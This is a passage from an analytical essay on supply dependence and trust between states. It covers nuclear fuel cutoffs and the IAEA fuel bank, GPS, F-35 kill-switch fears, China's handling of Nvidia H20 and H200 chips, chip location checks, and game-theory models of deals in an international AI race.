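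Iran's stronger example is the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States supplied in the 1960s and stopped fuelling after the revolution. Argentina provided new fuel in the early 1990s. When that fuel ran low in 2009, talks on a foreign replacement failed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to about 20% itself.

The same argument came up in 2025. In June, Fassihi, Sanger and Swan (2025) reported in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* that the United States had offered to help Iran get power reactors and fuel from a regional consortium. The United States wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium on its own soil. Iran's foreign ministry had already said it would welcome a consortium, but not as a replacement for its own programme, according to Space War. In the Stimson Center's *Broken Past, Broken Promises Make No Uranium Enrichment a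 Deal Breaker*, the historian Sina Azodi said that Iran's past failures to get fuel were part of the reason for its position, along with nationalism. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran had almost no practical need for its own enriched uranium because Russia was fuelling its only power reactor.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan, for countries whose supply has failed. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that this is enough to fill one large reactor or to refuel it three times. Governments and a private American group, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, pledged $150 million to set up the reserve and run it until 2036.

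A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it can't get fuel anywhere else. The IAEA must also have concluded that the country has not diverted nuclear material, and the agency's board must not be considering a safeguards dispute with it. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and pay the full cost of restocking the bank.

The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions, so the 35 governments on the board don't vote on each request. The Arms Control Association (2015) adds that the bank should not need consent from the state that originally supplied the uranium. Otherwise a government that had cut off a customer could also stop the bank from supplying that customer.

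Nobody had requested fuel from the IAEA's uranium bank by August 2024, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The IAEA designed the bank "to be used rarely", as Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, so the lack of requests doesn't make it a failure, but the system remains untested. The bank sells uranium that a factory still has to make into fuel for a particular reactor, and that factory's government might object to the sale. The transit agreements for moving the uranium are with Russia and China, and either might object to the customer.

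The bank would not have helped in the two best-known disputes. Horner says that India is ineligible because it accepts safeguards on only some of its facilities. The board has been considering Iran's safeguards record for most of the time since 2003. Suppliers are most likely to cut off a country they suspect of wanting a weapon, and the same suspicion can disqualify that country from using the bank.

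Many countries that might have used the fuel bank were suspicious of it from the start. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed assured fuel for countries that renounced enrichment. Later versions dropped that condition, but Horner and Meier found in *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* that developing countries still feared they would have to "surrender" rights and doubted the mechanism for releasing fuel. Every proposal up to that point had come from a current or potential supplier.

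The board approved the plan for the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The plan stated that buying from the bank would not affect a country's right to enrich uranium. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abstained. All three had already developed their own enrichment technology, so 90 tonnes of uranium in Kazakhstan was a poor substitute for being able to enrich it themselves. They may also have worried that renouncing enrichment would later become a condition again.

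### When can a supplier exploit dependence?

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why some suppliers can use their customers' dependence against them and others can't. Many global networks grow unevenly, so most connections run through a few hubs. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that carries payment messages between banks. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

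According to Farrell and Newman, a state can do this only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. At Tarapur the United States had both, through an American supplier and a licensing law. But France could enrich uranium too, so the United States was not the only hub. The licensing law also made it harder for Carter to keep his promise, since regulators and Congress could use it against his wishes.

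### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) looks like the perfect hub because the American military owns all its satellites. The satellites broadcast an open signal that anyone can use and encrypted signals for the United States and its chosen allies. From 1990 the military deliberately made the open signal less accurate, a practice called selective availability, which could cause errors of up to about 100 metres in civilian users' positions.

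In March 1996 President Clinton announced that the United States intended to stop deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal within a decade. He ended the practice in May 2000, and errors fell to between 10 and 20 metres. In 2007 the government said that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the signal in this way. This went further than a promise, because a later president could not bring the practice back by giving an order. However, Clinton had said in 2000 that the United States could still deny GPS to a particular region when its security was at risk, and the new satellites did not remove that danger.

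Two popular stories about GPS are much less well supported. According to the first, the United States interfered with the signal in 1996, when China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and two of the missiles went astray. A retired Chinese colonel told this to a Hong Kong newspaper in 2009 and said it had persuaded China to build its own system, BeiDou. Washington has never confirmed the story. According to China's official history, work on BeiDou began in 1994, so the missile tests can't have started it, although they may have made it more urgent.

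In the second story, India asked the United States for GPS data during its 1999 conflict with Pakistan in Kargil, and Washington refused. Indian newspapers often repeat this, usually without citing a document or naming an official. India could still receive the open signal, so any refusal probably concerned more precise data. The Indian government approved its own regional navigation system, now called NavIC, in 2006.

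GPS receivers don't transmit, so the United States can't cut off one customer's access to the open signal the way it can withhold a shipment of uranium. It has to jam or degrade the signal for everyone in an area, including friendly users. This makes GPS a poor tool for everyday pressure, but a country that might fight the United States or one of its allies could still lose the signal when it needs it.

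European governments said they were building Galileo because they did not want their transport and industry to depend on a foreign military system, and because they wanted a share of the market. In 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without such projects Europe would become a technological vassal. The same year the Pentagon wrote to European defence ministers to object, partly because Galileo's signals might interfere with its own. The United States and Europe agreed on compatible signals in 2004.

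Europe then became an unreliable partner itself. China joined Galileo in 2003 and pledged €200 million, but European governments kept it out of the secure service and the main decisions. China put its effort into BeiDou instead, and completed a worldwide system in 2020. This episode is much better documented than the missile story and is probably better evidence of why China wanted its own satellites. Britain helped to build Galileo, but lost its role in developing the secure service after voting to leave the European Union.

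### Can Washington ground its allies' fighter jets?

In March 2025 President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, and Europeans began to ask whether he could disable their American-made F-35 fighters. The Independent reported that a spokesman for the German arms company Hensoldt called a kill switch "more than just a rumour" but offered no evidence. The Pentagon denied that one existed, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025). TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reports that Belgium's defence chief and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the idea.

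The United States could do much the same thing without a switch. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst in Washington, told Breaking Defense (2025) that nobody could turn the aircraft off remotely, but that it depended on American maintenance support and spare parts. It also needs regular software updates. The Independent gives the example of Ukraine's F-16s, an older American fighter. Washington can't stop them from flying, but it can decline to update the equipment that jams enemy radar, which would make them less likely to survive a mission.

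In OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025), the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia said that rumours of a kill switch in the F-35 probably showed a lack of trust, even if the switch was a myth. Inspecting the jet for hidden functions would not resolve this distrust, because its owners already know that they need American updates.

The United States removed its ally Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme after Turkey took delivery of a Russian air defence system in 2019. American officials feared that the system would help Russia learn the aircraft's weaknesses. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion as a partner in the programme, and the United States kept the jets it had bought. Turkey also made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. Having to find other sources for them made the removal more expensive but did not prevent it.

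Israel negotiated more independence than most F-35 buyers. It installs some of its own electronics in the jets and can do more of the maintenance at home.

### What made dependence tolerable

A cutoff does its worst damage after stocks run out. Suppose a country loses *d* for each year without supplies, needs *T* years to find a replacement and holds *S* years of stock. Its loss is

d × (T − S)

or nothing if the stock lasts until the replacement arrives. With *d* at 10 and *T* at five years, two years of stock reduce the loss from 50 to 30, and five years of stock remove it. In the acceptance rule, this lowers L.

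Tarapur had just enough fuel to last until the French supply came in 1983. In the Rajya Sabha debate, a member recalled the prime minister saying that the fuel would last until 1984. But the same member said the station was running at only 40% to 50% of capacity, which may be partly why the stock lasted. Uranium is also unusually easy to store, whereas an air force that flies the F-35 can stockpile spare parts but not future software updates.

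Having several suppliers helps if they don't all act together. If each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of cutting a country off, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that they will adopt a common policy against the country, that chance rises to about 5.1%. India, for example, replaced the United States with France as its supplier in 1983, but by 1993 the main exporters had agreed on a rule that excluded India, and it had to turn to China, which had not joined their group.

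Bringing in a second supplier takes time, so a country has to start before it needs one. Ukraine first tested American fuel in its Soviet-designed reactors in 2005, when Russia was still a reliable source. By the time of the 2022 invasion, six of its fifteen reactors could use the American fuel, and Ukraine was able to stop buying from Russia. Ordinary phones now use several satellite navigation systems at once, so most users probably didn't notice when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019.

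A domestic alternative gives the most protection, but it is expensive and may not be fully domestic. India's first navigation satellites carried Swiss atomic clocks, and several of the clocks failed. By mid-2025 only four NavIC satellites were providing positions, the minimum a receiver needs. India has since built its own clocks. But even an imperfect alternative can help in negotiations. Rao could reject the French conditions partly because Indian scientists had already tested a substitute fuel for Tarapur.

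With nuclear technology, these precautions can alarm the supplier, because an enrichment plant can also serve a weapons programme and even a stock of fuel can look suspicious. The American negotiator Steve Witkoff said that Iran's seven to eight years of fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor showed that the reactor's civilian purpose was a "false pretense", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran*. The association replied that the fuel was not hidden and that IAEA inspectors had been tracking it. The United States had stopped fuelling the reactor after 1979, so Iran also had an ordinary reason to keep several years' supply.

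## Why did China hold back American AI chips it was allowed to buy?

A country that fears depending on a foreign supplier can keep buying while it prepares a replacement, as Ukraine did with Russian nuclear fuel. China has followed a much stricter version of that policy with AI chips. Since mid-2025, Washington has twice agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip it had blocked. Both times, Chinese companies wanted the chip, but Beijing kept most of the supply out.

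### The H20

Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market and made it weak enough to comply with America's 2023 export rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it anyway, which stopped sales. On 14 July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant the licences. The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 wasn't even Nvidia's third-best chip. He said the idea was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

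The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July and told it to hand over documents on the H20's security risks. The agency cited the American lawmakers' proposals for tracking chips, and said American experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence from an H20. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that such features would be "a gift to hackers". Nobody has publicly shown that he was wrong, but a buyer can't easily check such a denial.

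In August Nvidia agreed to pay the American government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials urged companies not to buy the chip, especially for government or national security work. That November Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that H20 sales for the quarter were only about $50 million. She said large orders had never arrived, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

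### The H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20. The Commerce Department published its conditions in January 2026. China could receive no more than half the volume Nvidia sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they left for China. Buyers had to show that they had adequate security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).

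The American government's share, which TechRepublic describes as a 25% cut of sales revenue, is legally a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, because American law doesn't allow a direct charge on exports. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so the arrangement requires shipping it through the United States. Officials in Beijing worried that someone could tamper with the chips there, according to unnamed sources whom TechRepublic cites second-hand. The worry had a precedent, since documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed National Security Agency staff opening parcels of American network equipment bound for foreign customers and installing surveillance devices.

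In mid-January, within days of the new American rules, Chinese customs officials told import agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to unnamed sources cited by news agencies. Two weeks later the agencies reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. But on 24 February David Peters, an American export enforcement official, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May about ten Chinese companies had American licences, but Nvidia still hadn't delivered any chips.

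Deliveries must have started after that. By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, a small number compared with the roughly 600,000 in Hong Kong. AsiaOne attributed the first figure to one unnamed person and the second to two.

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check. Kress said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The previous autumn, an eight-chip H200 server cost around 2 million yuan, or $300,000, on China's unofficial market. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 8,000 servers, containing 64,000 chips. The true number may be higher, because a server's price covers more than its chips. The estimate fits deliveries of about 10,000 each to several companies, but not sales of 600,000 chips, which would mean a price of only $4,000 each. Either Nvidia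 recorded most of the Hong Kong stock as sales in other quarters, or it had not yet recorded it as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. He left on 12 November over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. On 16 November the American government barred foreign data centres from using advanced American chips to serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced the halt in shipments the next day. Technopolis News presents this as Nvidia choosing to leave the Chinese market, which goes further than anything Kress said. Beijing had been turning most of the chips away for months,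 so Nvidia may have had little business there to give up. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want to know where exported chips end up because smugglers have been getting banned ones into China. Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that this smuggling was happening (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way of checking where their chips go.

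One way to check where a chip is located is to *ping* it, or send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. Even the southern tip of China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so that chip can't be in China. A secret key inside the chip signs the reply, which stops a smuggler from leaving an ordinary computer behind to answer in its place. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy.

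Pings are only one method the bill could require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of data centres and statements from companies as alternatives. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger with no legal training sensibly objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

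The bill is close to becoming law. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and related measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes chip tracking (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). As of 9 December the House had not voted on it, but could do so within days.

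An American official sees a location check as a reason to allow more exports, because it shows that a buyer hasn't passed the chips on. A Chinese buyer sees a chip that holds a key its owner can't read and regularly contacts a computer its owner doesn't control. The location check itself can't turn the chip off, but a supplier that controls the chip's internal software would need to add only one instruction to make the chip stop working when the computer doesn't reply.

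The acceptance rule shows how such a feature can make a buyer refuse a deal it was meant to save. Suppose a buyer sees a 6% chance that Washington will cut off supplies and a 1% chance of a hidden switch. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is about 6.9%, just under the 7.1% limit in the earlier example, where the buyer loses 5 by refusing. Now suppose a location check reassures Washington enough to halve the chance of a cut-off to 3%, but raises the buyer's estimate of the chance of a hidden switch to 5%. The total risk rises to 7.9%, and the buyer refuses. If the check raised that estimate only to 3%, the total would fall to 5.9% and the buyer would accept.

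Washington would learn little from location pings on chips that China may legally buy. The pings could show that an H200 was near Beijing, but not whether it was in Tencent's data centre or an army laboratory across town.

Nvidia has had to reassure both governments. In Beijing it denied that its chips could track anyone. In Washington, according to Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, its engineers were asked about adding location checks and answered, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America contrasts this with the public position of Nvidia's trade association, which called the requirement "potentially infeasible". Foster's account is consistent with the denial, because Nvidia may be able to add a feature that its chips don't have now. But if he is right, a Chinese buyer is relying on Nvidia and American law to keep location tracking out of the chips,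 and the law may soon change.

### Four explanations

Beijing has never published a full explanation of its policy on the H200. Outsiders have suggested four motives, which lead to different predictions.

| Motive | What Beijing should do | What should change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of hidden functions | Keep the chips out of sensitive systems, even where no Chinese chip can replace them | An inspection it trusts |
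| Fear of a later cut-off | Stockpile chips now, but avoid services that will need fresh supplies | A guarantee of supply that outlasts the present American government |
| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Refuse most where Chinese chips are good enough, and make exceptions where they aren't | Chinese chips that can compete without help |
| Bargaining | Tighten before negotiations and relax after a concession | A better offer, such as newer chips |

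The exceptions China made are the most informative evidence of why it held the chips back. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted companies to put Chinese processors first for *inference*, which means running a finished model.

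This is what a government protecting its chipmakers would do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and Nvidia's hardware and software are furthest ahead at this. Inference is easier to move to other chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical trouble and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still trying to use Huawei's chips for inference. Huawei's chips have improved since then. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips, though Zhipu is on an American blacklist and had little choice.

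The same exceptions suggest that China did not strongly fear hidden functions in the chips, since a government convinced that the H200 had a kill switch would hardly put it in the country's best AI laboratories. But they are consistent with a milder fear. An engineer can cut a training cluster off from the internet, and if it failed, the company would lose weeks of work. If the chips running a popular service failed, millions of people would notice within minutes. Keeping American chips out of inference therefore makes sense for security as well as for industrial policy, and so does the pressure on companies in 2025 to avoid the H20 for government work in particular.

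Orders for another Nvidia product will further test how much Beijing worries about what Nvidia might hide in its products. According to AsiaOne, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful model that American rules allow, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If Beijing lets the cards in, it can't be very worried. But it could still block them. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to cancel orders for an earlier card in the same series.

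A simple fear of being cut off is a weaker explanation than it might seem for why Beijing left hundreds of thousands of H200 chips outside the border. An H200 keeps working after the supply stops, unless it has a hidden switch, so a country that expected a ban should be stockpiling them.

The fear makes more sense if buying American chips slows down the Chinese replacement. In the earlier example of a cut-off, a two-year stock of chips reduced the loss from 50 to 30. But if buying that many H200s takes enough customers from Huawei and its Chinese competitors to delay the replacement from five years to eight, the loss rises to 60. The stockpile helps only if it delays the replacement by less than the two years it covers. Letting companies buy some H200s for training while reserving inference for Chinese chips is a reasonable way to get part of the stockpile without much of the delay.

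Fear of a cut-off is also hard to separate from the protection of industry, because a country may protect its chipmakers so that it can survive a cut-off. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News. Either motive could explain that preference. A believable American guarantee of permanent supply, which nobody has offered, would distinguish them, because it would remove the fear but not the wish for a profitable industry.

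Bargaining is harder still to test, because almost any sequence of events can be made to fit it. The timing of some of China's moves looks deliberate. The summons in July 2025 came two days after trade talks in Stockholm, and China's competition regulator accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law during another round in Madrid that September. Yet when Trump made a much larger concession and allowed the H200, Beijing blocked it at customs. Huang went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, and the chips still weren't delivered. A hard bargainer might have treated the concession as a starting point and held out for Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. Small deliveries did follow the May summit, but the needs of Chinese laboratories could equally explain them. Bargaining may explain some of the timing, but Beijing's preference for Chinese chips has lasted through threats, truces and concessions,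 which suggests that it isn't mainly a negotiating tactic.

Chinese companies didn't share their government's reluctance. Some obtained H200s through intermediaries, and by the end of October sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with banned Blackwell chips, over three times the price of one with H200s. In the week Huang resigned, Chinese AI companies were also trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing capacity outside China because they expected Washington to tighten the rules, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Rented capacity is even easier to cut off than a supply of chips, and Washington issued its new rule within days.

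The Chinese state therefore refused chips that Chinese companies were desperate to buy. The companies' eagerness doesn't show that the state was wrong. ByteDance gains from every H200 it installs, but if the chips later failed, or if Huawei fell further behind for lack of customers, much of the harm would fall on other companies and on the armed forces. These harms are externalities in Ding and Dafoe's sense, and a government that takes them into account can reasonably refuse the chips. It can also misjudge the tradeoff, because if Chinese AI developers fall behind for lack of computing power, the country may lose more than it gains from a stronger Huawei.

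### What Chinese officials heard from Washington

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's televised remark about addiction insulting, and that regulators then moved to discourage purchases of the H20. Chinese officials who wanted to argue that the chip was a trap could now quote the American commerce secretary, though his remark can't explain a policy of technological self-reliance that goes back to at least 2015.

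Others have described the same aim more politely. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". This may be little more than a chief executive's sales pitch, but an official in Beijing has less reason to read it that way, because the US government might one day use the market position that the company has won.

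American opponents of the sales, by contrast, wanted to protect the United States' lead and its national security. TechRepublic reported that Chris McGuire, a former official in President Biden's National Security Council, objected that more chips for China would mean fewer for American companies and a smaller American lead. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

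Lutnick's plan works only if America keeps selling, because China has a strong reason to build its own chips if it can't buy Nvidia's. The plan's critics would prefer that China got none of them. China could protect itself against either policy if it knew which one it faced. The worst outcome for China is that one administration makes its companies dependent on American chips and the next cuts them off.

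American officials' own statements confirmed the Chinese suspicion about dependence, and Washington's actions are evidence of the risk of a cut-off. Washington stopped exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The defence bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to McGuire, whom Shepardson and Freifeld quote. It would also give Congress power over future exports of advanced chips.

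The evidence of hidden functions is much weaker. The strongest is a news agency report from August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be heading for China illegally. That shows a willingness to tamper with hardware in transit, but the trackers were in the packaging and sometimes the servers, and were meant to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement, so their existence would not be secret. Even China's complaints have moved away from backdoors. When Congress took up the Act and two related bills in July 2026, the Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, objected to "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and to the politicising of trade, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

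China's best argument for caution may be that the latest change in American policy had little to do with anything China was offered or had agreed to. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, persuaded Congress to drop a measure similar to the new restrictions from the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A year later the president still supported Huang, but the scandal over Huang's relationship and Nvidia's compliance with export rules had pushed members of both parties to back the restrictions. A Chinese company deciding in January whether to build its next data centre around the H200 could not have predicted this.

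## What kind of deal would a weaker rival accept?

A Chinese company that bought H200s had to hope that Washington would keep wanting to sell them. A safer deal would give the leading state a lasting reason to keep its word. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use game theory to look for such a deal between two states racing to develop AI. They find that a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing knowledge with its rival, even when paying the rival to stop would fail.

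### A race between two states

The game has two players, a leader and a rival, and no fixed end. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, measured in steps, and the leader starts at least one step ahead. In each period, each player decides whether to pay for research, which may add one step to its stock.

One of the steps is *transformative AI*, a breakthrough large enough to change the contest between states, but nobody knows in advance which one. In every period after a state reaches it, that state gets a benefit and the other suffers a loss. Neither makes any further moves.

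Ordinary steps are useful too. If both states have taken a step, they split its benefit, but if only the leader has taken it, the leader gets all of it. Research by either state may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals misuse, and each failure harms both states.

Without a deal, the leader and the rival may race until one wins, or the rival may drop out once it falls too far behind. Under the deal, the rival does no research. Each time the leader takes a new step, it gives the rival one older step, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the deal ends permanently.

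The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first. The rival gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

In the game, a big lead protects against a race if ordinary steps forward aren't worth much, because a rival that is far behind gives up by itself. But if those steps are valuable enough, the rival will keep doing research however far behind it is. A deal may then be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

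In one of the paper's numerical examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of taking a step in each period. Each step that nobody has taken before has a 10% chance of being transformative AI, and the loss from coming second is four times the prize for coming first. Both sides accept the deal only if the leader is exactly two steps ahead. If the lead is one step, the rival prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

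The rival's chances of winning a race help explain this. With these numbers, they are about 35% from one step behind, 24% from two and 17% from three. A 35% chance is too good for the rival to give up, and the leader isn't worried enough by a 17% chance to share.

High stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the loss from coming second to a quarter of its previous size, the rival would accept a deal whatever the gap between the two sides, but the leader no longer cared enough about losing to offer one. Other values allow a deal across a wider range of gaps. If ordinary steps are valuable enough, no gap allows a deal.

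Stalin's scientists were three years from a bomb when Baruch spoke, so he looks like a rival who was too close to stop. The result also gives a distant rival a reason to speed up before negotiating. In the example, a rival three steps behind gets nothing, but it can get a deal by closing the gap to two.

### Why knowledge can work where money fails

Suppose a rival is two steps behind and can race only while the gap is three steps or less. The leader promises to pay the rival at the end of every period in which the rival does no research. The leader takes one step per period, so the gap will be three at the end of the first period and four at the end of the second.

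Once the gap is four, the rival can no longer race, so the leader has no reason to make the second payment. The rival can foresee this, so it will race in the second period instead of waiting for the money. The leader can foresee that race and won't make the first payment either, because it would gain nothing from it. The rival therefore refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment in advance wouldn't help, because the rival could take the money and race.

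If the leader instead shares one step per period, the gap is two after every period. The rival could start racing again at any time, so the leader always has as much reason to keep sharing as it had at the beginning. In Powell's terms, the deal prevents the shift in power that would otherwise make the leader's promise worthless.

Money can still work if discoveries are rare, because the payments may continue for so long that the rival is content to wait. Stafford and Trager find cases where both money and knowledge work and cases where only money does. Only knowledge works when ordinary progress is fast but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

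### Testing the assumptions

AI research has no unit of measurement equivalent to the steps in the game. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over everything it had discovered up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A date would be simpler, but the gap in ability could change even if the delay stayed the same. If the leader takes four steps a year, a one-year delay leaves the rival four steps behind. If progress doubles in speed, the leader can keep its promise and the rival will still be eight steps behind.

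Knowing the size of the gap can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study a race in which states can trade safety for speed. Learning about each other's capabilities reduces the risk of a disaster if the states discover that they are far apart, but increases it if they discover that they are close.

The basic game also assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption for one side at a time. In the first variation, the rival can do research in secret, though a failure would reveal the research. For some parameter values, the rival gains by cheating, so the leader won't offer a deal. But if transformative AI is probably many periods away, or failures are likely or damaging, the rival does better by keeping its promise even though nobody is checking.

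In the other variation, the rival can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares a step on fixed dates. This can also work, but the gap between them grows or shrinks with the leader's luck. Suppose a step is due every three periods and the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period. By the first date, the leader has a 22% chance of having made no discoveries and a 35% chance of having made two or three. After a run of bad luck, it may have nothing left to share, and the rival won't know whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

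Neither variation covers the case where neither state knows how advanced the other is, which is closer to the position of the United States and China. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader gains little from hiding discoveries, because hiding them means keeping them out of its products. They accept that the leader could secretly get closer to transformative AI, but note that the rival has already given up on getting there first. This seems too relaxed, because an AI developer could use a secret advance to speed up its own research without ever selling it. A rival that thought it was two steps behind might be four behind, and would have lost its ability to race without knowing it.

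A sudden leap would have the same effect. In the game, each state moves at most one step at a time, but a discovery that put the leader five steps ahead would end the rival's threat at once. The deal also depends on nobody knowing when transformative AI will arrive. If both sides knew it was two steps away, the rival might expect the leader to stop sharing, and the deal could unravel as the cash payments did.

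For the rival, the deal's most serious gap is that it doesn't limit how the leader uses its power after winning. Sharing knowledge gives the leader a reason to behave well only during the race. The deal makes it certain that the rival will come second, which the game represents as a fixed loss in each period. But if transformative AI gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage, the rival could lose its independence.

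Stafford and Trager's historical example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, doesn't settle what kind of deal a weaker rival would accept. The states that gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology already knew what a world with nuclear powers was like, and several rival powers had the bomb and could deter one another.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists three things that a leading state could share: the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and training methods; access to finished AI systems; and the money earned from AI. The paper focuses mainly on poorer countries, and a rival would probably want more from the same list.

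*Benefit-sharing* means giving others income or services from a technology, while *power-sharing* means giving them capabilities or control that strengthen them against the giver. The two overlap, because a large enough income can pay for an army. But a state that gives up its own AI programme in return for services is in a weak position if the services stop, so it may insist on a share of power.

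The forms of sharing below run roughly from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

| What the leader offers | How easily the leader can withdraw it | How much it strengthens the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an AI model on the leader's computers | Within hours | Considerably while it lasts, but little afterwards |
| Rented computing power | Within hours or days | Considerably, if the recipient trains its own models and keeps them |
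| A share of profits | Before the next payment | Depends on what the recipient can buy |
| Chips | Only through a kill switch, though it can refuse to sell more | A great deal, until the chips are out of date |
| A copy of a model's weights | It can't, but it can withhold later versions | A great deal at first, less as the model ages |
| Training methods and expertise | It can't | The most, because the recipient can build later models itself |

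A vote or veto over how the leader develops its most advanced AI would also give the rival a share of power. It is hard to place in this order because its value depends on whether the leader can ignore it.

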